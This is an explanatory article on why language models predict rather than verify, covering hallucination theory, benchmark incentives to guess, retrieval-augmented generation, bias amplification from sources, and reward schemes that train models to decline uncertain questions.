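# Whether language models predict rather than verify, and how they pass on bias from polluted sources

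## What is the difference between predicting text and verifying a claim?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and many people use them to look things up. Developers train the models on enormous collections of writing, much of it from the web, where accurate writing is mixed with errors and one-sided accounts.

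Critics conclude from this that a system trained only to produce likely text cannot check whether the text is true, and so will pass on whatever its sources contain. Bender, Gebru and colleagues raised an early form of this concern in 2021, when they warned that generated text could repeat or amplify biases that harm marginalised groups (cited in Türkoğlu 2026, *Large Language Models*, an overview for engineers).

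The criticism combines two questions that may have different answers. One is whether language models can verify claims or only predict text. The other is whether any failure to verify explains the bias they pass on. A model might check some claims well and still repeat a slanted account, for reasons that checking its claims would not address.

### What training rewards

Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols, replaces it with a new symbol, and repeats. In *Large Language Models*, Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026) shorten the string abcababc by replacing ab with d to get dcddc, then dc with e to get ede. On English text from the web, this method expands a set of roughly a hundred characters into a vocabulary on the order of ten thousand tokens. One side effect is that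 the network receives the name DEEPSEEK as D/EEP/SEE/K. When Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds the name contains, it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials.

A language model takes a sequence of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example "The capital of Germany is", after which most of the probability should go to "Berlin". The model writes a sentence by adding one token at a time and running again on the longer text.

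Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts the network's numerical weights so as to make one number small:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_N$ are the tokens of the training text. The loss $L$ is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each actual next token. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) shows that minimizing $L$ is the same as maximizing the probability of the training text.

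Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that ten training texts contain the words "The capital of Germany is". Eight continue with "Berlin". Two, by writers with an old atlas, continue with "Bonn", once the capital of West Germany. Compare two models:

| Continuation | Share of the texts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | 80% | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Bonn | 20% | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Average loss (natural log) | | 0.50 | 0.93 |

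Model A matches the proportions in the text and has the lower loss. Model B gives nearly all its probability to the true answer, but its loss is almost twice as high because it gave two of the texts a probability of only 1%. A separate rule then chooses which token to print. If the rule always takes the most probable token, the output is "Berlin" every time. If it draws at random according to the probabilities, model A prints "Bonn" in about one run out of five.

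The training formula does not refer to the things a text describes, such as Germany. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) explains that each training step raises the probability of the token in the dataset, which the field calls the "ground truth", and that the other tokens lose probability only because the probabilities must sum to one. A true continuation that isn't in the text therefore loses probability along with the false ones.

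A model must still encode a great many facts to reach a low loss, because most writing about Germany, for example, names the right capital. The difference between likely text and true text is clearest in details that no rule determines. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) imagine a sentence about a woman who "had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday". "Sandwich" is a good suggestion for a phone keyboard to make after "tuna", but if a model makes up a sentence like this about somebody's lunch, it is nearly always false. Kalai and Vempala also prove that a model well fitted to text will make some errors of this kind even when every training sentence is true.

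Kalai and colleagues locate the problem in what a model is fitted to match, which is the distribution of text. A popular version of the criticism is based instead on the fact that a model produces one word at a time, but they point out that this is statistically no more informative than the fact that people speak one word at a time.

Pretraining is also only the first stage. It yields a base model, which continues text, and post-training then shapes how the model answers. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a current sequence: 7.1 trillion tokens of pretraining, about 100 billion more weighted towards science and reasoning, then example answers, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. (Meta's Llama 3 models learned from about 15 trillion tokens.)

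These later stages reward different things. Training on example answers is still next-token prediction, but on a small, carefully chosen set of texts. In preference tuning, people compare answers, and training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. Türkoğlu stresses that the preferred answers need not be true, though this tuning can help with accuracy. In an OpenAI study, InstructGPT, an early model tuned this way, was given tasks where it was meant to use only a supplied text. It added other material 21% of the time, compared with 41% for the older GPT-3.

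The critics' description is least accurate for reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. A program compares the model's final answer with a known solution and rewards a match. During this kind of training, DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a 2024 mathematics competition. So a check that could reject an answer did shape the model. But the training program does the checking, and it needs questions with known answers. The DeepSeek team listed tasks without reliable grading as an open problem.

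### What verification requires

Verifying a claim means testing it against evidence that doesn't depend on anyone having made the claim, and being able to reject it if it fails. Journalists do this by hand. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) opens with an example from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, which checked Donald Trump's statement in a 2020 debate that he had brought back 700,000 manufacturing jobs and that Obama and Biden had "brought back nothing".

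PolitiFact's evidence was job figures, which did not depend on what Trump said. The gain was about 450,000 jobs under Trump before the pandemic and 916,000 under Obama, counting from the recovery after the Great Recession. That starting point is a standard of acceptance that the fact-checker has to choose and defend, because a count from an earlier month would include the recession's losses. PolitiFact was free to rate the claim "False", and it did.

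Verification is weaker without any one of these parts. Guo and colleagues describe early systems that labelled claims true or false from their wording alone. These systems could reject a claim, but they had no evidence, so they missed well-presented falsehoods. Ten web pages that copy one press release count as one piece of evidence, even if an answer links to all ten. A system that must always answer and then looks for citations to fit may have plenty of evidence, but it cannot reject anything.

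Even a proper automated check usually shows only whether the evidence supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. Guo and colleagues prefer the labels "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false" because in many cases the systems never assess the evidence itself. Most approaches assume that their source, such as Wikipedia, is trustworthy.

### Memory, documents and the world

How much a check can establish depends on where its evidence comes from. The easiest source to consult is the model's learned memory, meaning what it can state from training alone. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Checking any of those dates against the model's memory would draw on the same training that produced them, so the check may not be independent.

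A document check compares the claim with a text that someone has supplied. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines a sentence *s* as attributable to a passage *P* if an ordinary reader would affirm "According to *P*, *s*". For example, if a passage gives George Harrison's date of birth as February 1943 and the release date of the album *Wonderwall Music* as November 1968, the sentence "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" passes, even though a reader has to work out his age from the two dates. This kind of check is comparatively tractable. Kalai and Vempala note that anyone who can compare an answer with its source can also filter out the answers that contradict it. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately designed the test not to judge whether *P* is right, and they leave the quality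 of the source to a separate measure.

Checking a claim against the world requires something other than prose, such as running a program to see whether it passes its tests or crashes, taking a measurement, or using a proof checker that accepts only valid steps. Web search is harder to classify because it is a tool that returns documents. It tests a claim against the world only to the extent that those documents are based on something other than each other.

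An answer can therefore agree with the source document and still be wrong about the world. Lewis and colleagues, who introduced retrieval-augmented generation in 2020, gave their system a 2016 copy of Wikipedia and asked it who held various national offices. Türkoğlu reports that its accuracy was 70% for the leaders of 2016 and 4% for those of 2018. An out-of-date name could still match the encyclopedia. *FAITH* (2026) documents a more troubling case, called "misleading override", in which a model first gave the correct answer and then changed it to a wrong one after retrieval supplied a misleading passage.

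Models that do well with one source of evidence do not always do well with another. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on answering from memory, from a supplied document and with a search tool, among other tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat GPT-5 from memory (63.2% to 55.8%) and from documents (74.2% to 69.6%), but scored well below it with search (63.9% to 77.7%). These tasks test answering rather than checking, but the results suggest that "factuality" is not a single skill.

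### Where a check could enter a search-based answer

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means searching for documents and placing them in the model's input before the model answers. A typical system works in six steps, and each could include a check.

1. **Question.** A user asks something, possibly with a false assumption built in. A system could test the assumption before doing anything else.
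2. **Search query.** Software turns the question into one or more searches. Search Engine Journal reports an account by Google's Nikola Todorovic of how the company's AI answers split a complex question into parallel sub-queries. Nothing prevents one of those from looking for contrary evidence.
3. **Ranking.** The search engine orders the pages it finds. Google tells site owners that ordinary search optimisation still applies to its AI features, so publishers already know how to compete for these places. A check on the source itself belongs here. Schlichtkrull (2024), in *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning*, built a dataset of 6,709 short reports on news outlets and found that they helped retrieval-augmented models. *MEDIAREF* (2026) continues that work with reports on an outlet's ownership, political bias and fact-checking record.
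4. **Input.** The system puts the selected passages in front of the model along with the question. Order matters, since models use evidence less well from the middle of a long input. At this point a system could compare the passages and ask whether they share an origin.
5. **Answer.** The model generates text token by token, exactly as before, with the passages now influencing the probabilities. It could call a calculator or another tool, or decline to answer.
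6. **Citations.** The system attaches links to sentences. The "According to *P*" test fits here. It can also expose an answer that came from learned memory: Lewis and colleagues' system was sometimes right when no retrieved document contained the answer.

Systems most often omit checks on the source. Schlichtkrull writes that retrieval-augmented models "are not typically expected to distrust retrieved documents". Automated fact-checkers have a similar gap. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) explicitly assumes that the evidence documents are factual.

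### Pollution, inheritance and amplification

Polluted input is training text, retrieved documents or questions that contain distortions, whether or not anyone planted them. False claims are the most obvious kind of distortion, and checking them against the world can in principle catch them.

Informational bias is harder to check, because every sentence may be true. The slant comes from which facts a writer includes, stresses or leaves out. Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, give the example of a 2019 congressional election in North Carolina, rerun because of allegations of illegal ballot harvesting. Their system received a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a centrist article. Its answer focused on Trump's rally for the Republican candidate and reduced the scandal to "controversies related to election fraud". Some of that emphasis is explained by the question,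 which asked about Trump. Even so, a fact-checker could approve much of a text like this line by line and miss the slant, which shows only in comparison with what the other articles stressed.

A text can contain a stereotype without making a claim that can be checked. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) grades sentences about gender from +3, for a stereotype stated as fact, to −3, for its opposite stated as fact. A stereotype in a quoted opinion scores +1.

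An answer inherits bias when a distortion in its sources reappears in it. It amplifies the bias when the distortion is stronger, or makes up a larger share of the content, than in the sources it was given. Suppose three articles contain 100 facts in total, and 10 of those serve a slant. A ten-fact answer that includes one slanted fact inherits the bias at its original strength. If it includes three, the slanted share rises from 10% to 30%. Lai and colleagues explain how this could happen without any false statement, since an answer has to condense many facts into a few and standard RAG training does not penalise a lopsided selection.

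Studies use the word "amplification" for different comparisons. Lai and colleagues use "selective amplification" to describe a system reproducing slanted facts from one political side at a higher rate than those from another, which can happen even when the answer as a whole is less slanted than the articles. Research on stereotypes often compares a model with retrieval to the same model without it. Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, found less bias with retrieval across more than 13 types of bias. That is evidence about the effect of adding documents, but it doesn't show whether the answers were more or less biased than the documents.

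## Why does a model trained on correct text still state falsehoods?

Language models can repeat falsehoods from their sources, but they also state falsehoods that appear in no source. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". DeepSeek gave a different title and placed the degree at Harvard, and Llama gave a third title and placed it at MIT. The real title is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*, and the degree is from Carnegie Mellon. Probably none of the three wrong answers came from a polluted web page. Researchers call plausible false statements like these hallucinations, and they have to be separated out to measure how much falsehood chatbots inherit from their sources.

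Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces hallucinations even when every training text is true, and that post-training fails to remove them because the usual tests reward guessing. They prove the first claim as a theorem. The second is an argument about incentives, and several training experiments now provide evidence about it.

### Using a text generator as a classifier

The theorem connects writing correct statements with recognising them. It divides a set of plausible strings into valid strings, V, and errors, E. For example, the strings might be the 365 possible answers to a question about one person's birthday, plus "I don't know". One date is right and "I don't know" is also acceptable, so there are two valid strings and 364 errors.

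Kalai and colleagues define an "Is-It-Valid" problem, in which a classifier must label a string as valid or as an error. Half of the test strings follow the distribution of the training text, which the theorem assumes to be free of errors. The other half are picked uniformly at random from E, the set of errors.

Nobody asks the model whether the string is valid. The theorem instead takes the probability $\hat p(x)$ that the model would generate the string $x$ and compares it with a cut-off of $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of errors. A string above the cut-off gets the label "valid", and any other string gets the label "error". In the birthday example the cut-off is 1/364, or about 0.27%. Any language model becomes a classifier in this way, and the theorem relates its two error rates:

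$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

- **err** is the share of false strings in the model's output, if the output follows the model's own probabilities.
- **err_iiv** is the share of Is-It-Valid test strings that the cut-off labels wrongly.
- **|V|/|E|** is the number of valid strings divided by the number of errors. For the birthday it is 2/364, or about 0.005. It is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
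- **δ** compares the model with the training text. Take all the strings above the cut-off and call them T. Then $\delta = |\hat p(T) - p(T)|$, the gap between the probability the model gives to these strings and the share of the training text that they make up.

Here is the bound for three models, assuming that the text always gives the right date:

| Model | err_iiv | δ | Lower bound on err | Actual err |
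|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every date a probability of 1/365 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| Gives the right date 99% | 0 | 0.01 | none | 0.01 |
| Always answers "I don't know" | 0.5 | 1 | none | 0 |

The model in the top row has not learned the birthday. It gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the cut-off, so it labels every date an error, including the right one, and gets the whole valid half of the test wrong. The bound then implies that nearly all its answers are false. The model in the bottom row never makes an error, but only because it gives all its probability to a string that never appears in the training text. That makes δ as large as it can be, so the bound no longer implies any errors.

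The proof treats strings above and below the cut-off separately. Each error above the cut-off adds $1/(2|E|)$ to the classifier's error rate, because half of the test consists of errors, all equally likely. The model generates that same string with a probability of more than $1/|E|$, which is more than twice as much.

Below the cut-off, the classifier's mistakes are valid strings. If these make up a share *m* of the training text, they add *m*/2 to the classifier's error rate. The model must also place a share *m* of its probability below the cut-off, give or take the discrepancy δ. Very little of that probability can go to valid strings, since each one below the cut-off gets at most $1/|E|$ and all of them together get at most $|V|/|E|$. The rest goes to errors. Adding the two cases gives the theorem.

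### Why pretraining keeps δ small

A model could escape the bound with a large δ, so the argument depends on pretraining keeping δ small. Suppose the strings in T make up 40% of the training text but the model gives them only 30% of its probability. Multiply the probability of every string in T by a factor *s* and rescale so that the total is still one. The pretraining loss *L* then changes at the rate

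$$\left.\frac{dL}{ds}\right|_{s=1} = \hat p(T) - p(T)$$

In this case the rate is −0.1, so a small increase in *s* lowers the loss. The absolute value of the rate equals δ. Whenever δ is not zero, a simple adjustment would lower the loss, and training should make that adjustment if the network is flexible enough.

δ is a weak measure of calibration, the agreement between assigned probabilities and actual frequencies. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Having a δ of zero does not require much knowledge, since a model that gives every string the same probability also achieves it. For evidence that real base models are calibrated, Kalai and colleagues point to OpenAI's results for GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well before reinforcement learning and less well afterwards. Kalai and Vempala caution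 that calibration on a multiple-choice test is not the same as calibration over generated text, so this supports the assumption only indirectly.

### Facts that appear once

The general bound gives a number only when err_iiv is known. Kalai and colleagues work one out for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. For example, a model can't work out a stranger's birthday from its skill at grammar or arithmetic.

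They use the singleton rate, sr, which is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. (Examples that say "I don't know" do not count as answers.) The idea goes back to an estimator by Alan Turing. If 20% of the items in a large sample turned up only once, then roughly 20% of further draws will be items that the sample did not contain. With a probability of at least 99%, any training algorithm then produces a model with

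$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question *c*. Take 20% singletons, 364 wrong dates per person and 100 million training examples:

$$0.2 - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln(10^8)}{10^4} - \delta \;\approx\; 0.2 - 0.0055 - 0.0146 - \delta \;\approx\; 0.18 - \delta$$

A well-calibrated base model would give a false birthday in at least 18% of its responses. With one million examples, the correction for sample size lowers this minimum to about 0.08 − δ.

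The forced errors are on birthdays that the training data doesn't contain. A model could memorise all the birthdays that appear once, and these singletons only provide an estimate of how many are missing. The trained model cannot depend on the true date of a missing birthday, so we can treat that date as if it were drawn at random after training. No classifier could then do better than chance on it.

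Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that memorises every answer it has seen and guesses at random on other questions, declining to answer as often as the training text does. In the example above, this model errs at most about 20.1% of the time, so the lower bound could not be much higher.

The theorem assumes that people ask about facts as often as the training text mentions them, but real users may ask about obscure people more or less often than that. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the paper published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) write that follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns largely corroborate the relation between singletons, calibration and hallucination.

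Kalai and Vempala had proved an earlier version of the result that did not include questions or "I don't know" answers. They noted that it poorly explains invented references, a notorious kind of hallucination. Authors advertise their work, so most titles appear several times, on a personal page, in an index and in other people's bibliographies, and statistics don't force a model to get them wrong. The same is probably true of the title of Kalai's dissertation.

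Invented titles may instead come from a poor model that represents the material badly even though the text contains it. Kalai and colleagues give the example of an older kind of model that predicts each word from only the previous two. It cannot distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from the same sentence with "He", so it cannot reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If both sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. Letter counting is a modern example. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, but DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. A better model removes this kind of error, but it still cannot supply a birthday that nobody wrote down and can only decline to answer.

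### What follows from the theorem

The theorem applies to base models, and Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that all language models must hallucinate. A system could use a table of questions and answers plus a calculator, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would predict ordinary text very poorly, so its δ would be large.

Nor does the theorem depend on word-by-word generation, since any method that fits the distribution of text well faces the same bound.

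The theorem assumes error-free training text, which makes it a stronger explanation of why models invent falsehoods, because false text cannot be the cause. The same assumption limits how far the theorem applies to polluted sources. Kalai and colleagues expect false training text to raise the error rate ("garbage in, garbage out"), but they do not analyze this effect formally.

The theorem links a model's ability to generate true statements to its ability to tell them from false ones, but it does not show that models lack either ability. Where the cut-off classifies well, as it does for spelling, the lower bound on errors is close to zero. It classifies unseen birthdays badly because the information is missing, and a human who had read the same text would do no better. The classifier also uses only the probability of generating a string, and cannot look anything up, run a calculation or reason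 about the claim. Separate experiments are needed to test whether a model can check a statement when someone asks it to.

### Why guessing survives post-training

Post-training could teach a model to decline to answer when it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues think the usual grading discourages this. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns one point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right is therefore worth 0.1 points on average. However unsure the model is, some guess has a higher expected score than declining to answer.

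"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for answering "I don't know." The exception is WildBench, which rates replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest that "I don't know" might still score lower (3 or 4) than a fair answer containing hallucinations (5 or 6).

The *Nature* version adds a comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

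| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Points per 100 questions if a wrong answer costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −5 |

o4-mini has higher accuracy in the table than GPT-5-mini, although it gives more than three times as many wrong answers. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that wrong answers carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini answered almost everything and came out slightly ahead, with 21.8% correct against 20.2% for o4-mini. Its accuracy in the table is lower because it declined more questions.

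This is good evidence that the usual metric ranks the wrong model higher, but weaker evidence that the metric drives what developers build, since OpenAI released a model that declines most of these questions even though this somewhat lowers its accuracy score.

### Stating the price of a wrong answer

The proposed remedy is to put the grading rule into the question itself. The model is told to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, where *t* is a confidence target. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's chance of being right is *q*, the expected score for answering is

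$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when *q* is greater than *t*. A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a target of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. For a target of 0.75, the 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3, which is also the figure in the *Nature* version. A penalty of 2 would make guessing worthwhile above 67%.

Several Indian entrance exams penalize wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to do the same, because a separate hallucination test is easy to ignore when every other test rewards guessing. They also want each question to state the penalty and how confident a model should be before it answers. The same model could then score best at every confidence threshold.

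In a February 2026 test, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered every SimpleQA question twice, and the system declined to answer if the same model judged its two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary grading, this precaution lowered accuracy for all four models, for example from 49% to 36% for Grok 4. With a stated penalty of 1 for wrong answers, it raised all four models' scores, for example from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-5. When the stated penalty was zero, the model instead picked the better of its two answers and never declined, which also helped slightly.

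The models declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly often enough. Without the precaution, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that always printed "I don't know" would have scored higher. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge a practical objection, which is that chatbot users rarely state a confidence target, so a model that behaves well when told the stakes may still have to work them out in ordinary use.

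Search can supply a missing fact, such as a birthday, and several studies have found fewer hallucinations with retrieval. But some questions have no answer on the web, and some searches return nothing useful. In those cases, right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing, and the proof that abstaining is never optimal doesn't depend on how the model obtained its beliefs.

### Training models to decline

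Experiments since 2025 have tested the incentive directly by changing the reward. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on factual questions by reinforcement learning. One version received +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. Another received +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence target of 0.5. These are the results on the CRAG benchmark:

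| | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without retrieved documents** | | | |
| Before this training | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0.0% |
| Reward of 0 for declining | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |
| **With retrieved documents** | | | |
| Before this training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Reward of 0 for declining | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

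Under the right-or-wrong reward, the model almost completely stopped abstaining, even when it had documents to read, as we would expect from Kalai and colleagues' argument. This result is the clearest support for their view that search does not remove the incentive to guess.

The reason is how the training algorithm, GRPO, uses rewards. The model answers the same question several times, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards for that group more likely. If a group contains only wrong answers and "I don't know", the right-or-wrong reward gives all of them −1, so the model learns nothing from the group. If declining gets 0 instead, it has a higher reward than the wrong answers and becomes more likely. In a group that includes a correct answer, the correct answer still gets the highest reward.

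Averaged over four benchmarks with retrieval, changing the reward cut wrong answers from 47.7% to 18.8%, but it also cut correct answers from 52.2% to 44.4%. That is about 29 fewer errors and 8 fewer correct answers per hundred questions, which is a net improvement if an error does more than roughly a quarter as much harm as a correct answer does good. Wei and colleagues also tried giving the model 0.5 points for declining to answer. This reduced wrong answers on CRAG further, to 15.8%, but the model then declined a third of the questions.

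*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found the same trade-off. Moderate rewards for abstention cut wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models. *KARL* (2026) describes how this training can fail through an "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups of responses contain only wrong answers and refusals, so declining repeatedly earns the most reward, until the model declines everything and has no correct answers left to learn from.

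*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) proposes a reward for search agents, which run their own searches before answering. The reward for declining a question is one minus the agent's estimated chance of answering it correctly, and it is lowered if the agent declines too often overall. An agent that can usually find the answer therefore gains little by declining.

All of these methods fix the penalty for an error during training. Getting one model to follow whatever confidence target the user states proved harder. Wu and colleagues had tried using the $t/(1-t)$ penalty with randomly chosen targets, but the model behaved the same at every target. Some researchers concluded that a single model lacks the capacity to handle every level of risk. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found a simpler explanation in the arithmetic of GRPO.

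GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half the responses in a group decline to answer and the other half are wrong. At a target of 0.5, the rewards are 0 and −1, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the adjusted values are +1 and −1. At a target of 0.9, the rewards are 0 and −9, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5. The adjusted values are again +1 and −1, so the division has removed the difference between the mild penalty and the severe one.

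He and colleagues dropped the division. They also scaled rewards down at high targets as training went on, because the penalty grows without limit as the target approaches 1 and would otherwise outweigh everything else. With these changes, a model with 4 billion parameters did respond to the target. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions it declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. This accuracy is still below the 90% requested, but the results show that one model can learn to adjust to different targets. When told to answer everything, the model was about as accurate as one that had received ordinary right-or-wrong training.

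RLCR, an alternative to the confidence-target method, trains a model to report a numerical confidence next to each answer, and an outside rule then discards the doubtful answers. In a comparison of the two methods, neither was clearly better. On a score that combines correctness with willingness to answer, RLCR did better at 4 billion parameters (0.173 to 0.153) and the confidence-target method did better at 30 billion (0.188 to 0.146).

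The averages combine very different results for mathematics and facts. On the same score, a model that declines every question gets 0. Training with confidence targets raised the 30-billion-parameter model's score on competition mathematics from −0.169 to 0.091. SimpleQA-Verified tests factual memory, which people rely on when they use a chatbot as a reference work. On that test, the score rose from −0.309 to −0.132, so the model would still have done better to decline every question. He and colleagues suggest that errors on such questions mostly reflect missing knowledge, which leaves the model little basis for separating the questions it can answer from those it can't.

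Learning to decline lets a model reject an answer, which is one part of verification, but doesn't give it independent evidence. In use, the model has only its own probabilities and any documents it has found. Those probabilities may be a fair guide to whether its answer is reliable when the question is about an obscure birthday, because its guesses scatter over the calendar. They are a worse guide when many training texts repeat a falsehood. A model can give a popular myth the same high probability as the name of a capital city, and state it however high the confidence required for an answer.

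## Which version does a model learn when its training text contradicts itself?

Kalai and colleagues' lower bound on errors assumes training text without mistakes. Real training text contains most popular myths along with their corrections, and the loss formula gives a model no reason to side with the corrections. Suppose a question appears many times, half the time with the right answer and half the time with one particular wrong answer. If the model gives the right answer a probability of $q$ and the wrong answer the rest, its average loss is

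$$L(q) = -\tfrac12\log q - \tfrac12\log(1-q)$$

The loss is lowest at $q = 0.5$, where it equals 0.69. It rises to 1.20 at both $q = 0.9$ and $q = 0.1$, so a preference for the truth raises the loss exactly as much as an equally strong preference for the falsehood.

Scattered errors could still give the true version an advantage, for two reasons. The simpler reason is that people who get a sum right all give the same answer, while people who get it wrong often give different ones. If half the texts are right and the other half divide evenly among ten wrong answers, a model that copies these proportions gives the right answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 5%. A system that always prints the most probable answer will then always be right, even though the model gives half its probability to wrong answers.

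Networks may also have a real preference for the truth because of how they learn. Patterns that hold across many texts improve a network's predictions the most. The rules of algebra help it predict thousands of correct solutions, whereas it has to memorise each random slip separately. This reasoning follows the minimum description length principle, under which the best theory is the one that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data. But a false rule that everyone applies consistently is also a pattern, and the principle gives no reason to expect a network to learn it less well.

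### Training on problems solved both ways

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested these ideas by training small transformers from scratch, which allowed full control over their training text. The main corpus has 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, each appearing once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one.

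In one version of the corpus, the errors are random. For example, the correct solution simplifies 3(2x + 5) − 4x to 2x + 15, and the wrong one has a mistake in the last step that gives 2x + 11. In the other version, the wrong solutions apply the same false rule to every problem of a type. One such rule is a(b + c) = ab + c, which would turn the same expression into 2x + 5.

Krestnikov then measured how much probability the trained model gave to the correct solution, compared with every wrong solution that the error-generating program could have written:

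$$\text{share} = \frac{c}{c + w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n}$$

Here $c$ is the probability of the correct solution, and $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the probabilities of the $n$ possible wrong ones.

A model that only reproduces the frequencies in the corpus scores 50%, because half of the solutions it read were correct. The number of possible wrong solutions doesn't matter, since the sum includes all of them. A score above 50% therefore indicates a preference for the correct solution that frequency can't explain.

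Here are the results on the main corpus, averaged over four training runs per size:

| Parameters | Random errors: share | Random errors: correct solution against the one error in the corpus | Random errors: pairs in which the correct solution wins | One false rule: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
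| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

When errors are random, the 86-million-parameter model gives the correct solution 59.0% of the probability, a real but modest preference. The smaller models show no preference on this corpus. Small models also assign probability to strings that never appeared in their training text, so their low scores don't mean that they prefer errors. In a related test on a corpus with no errors, where a perfect score would be 100%, the 3.5-million-parameter model scored 64.1% and the 86-million-parameter model scored 99.7%. On a second corpus, in which each problem comes with either a correct or a wrong solution, the preference appears from 12 million parameters and reaches 59.4% at the largest size.

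When the errors follow one false rule, models of all sizes show no preference for the truth. Their scores range from 43.5% to 48.8%, slightly below 50%, mainly because the false solutions are shorter on average and models tend to give shorter strings more probability. Among problems whose solutions have equal length, the scores range from 46.7% to 49.3%.

### Why comparing two answers exaggerates the preference

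Most earlier research on contradictory text compares the correct answer with a single wrong one. This can be misleading, as the middle columns of the table show. Suppose a model gives half its probability to the correct solution and divides the rest evenly among twelve wrong ones, about the average number possible in the main corpus. Each wrong solution gets about 4%, so the correct one wins every pairwise comparison with 92% of the pair's probability. But the model has no overall preference for correct solutions, because the wrong ones together get the other 50%.

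At 86 million parameters, the share is 9 points above chance, and the two pairwise measures are 28 and 37 points above. At the smaller sizes, the pairwise measures show a large preference, but the share shows none.

Krestnikov had made the same mistake and withdrew three claims from the first version of the paper. One was that the preference for truth exists in models of every size. Another was that models favour a consistent false rule over the truth because the rule is simpler, when the real cause was the length of the solutions. The most important was that models filter out a false system more strongly when its description is longer.

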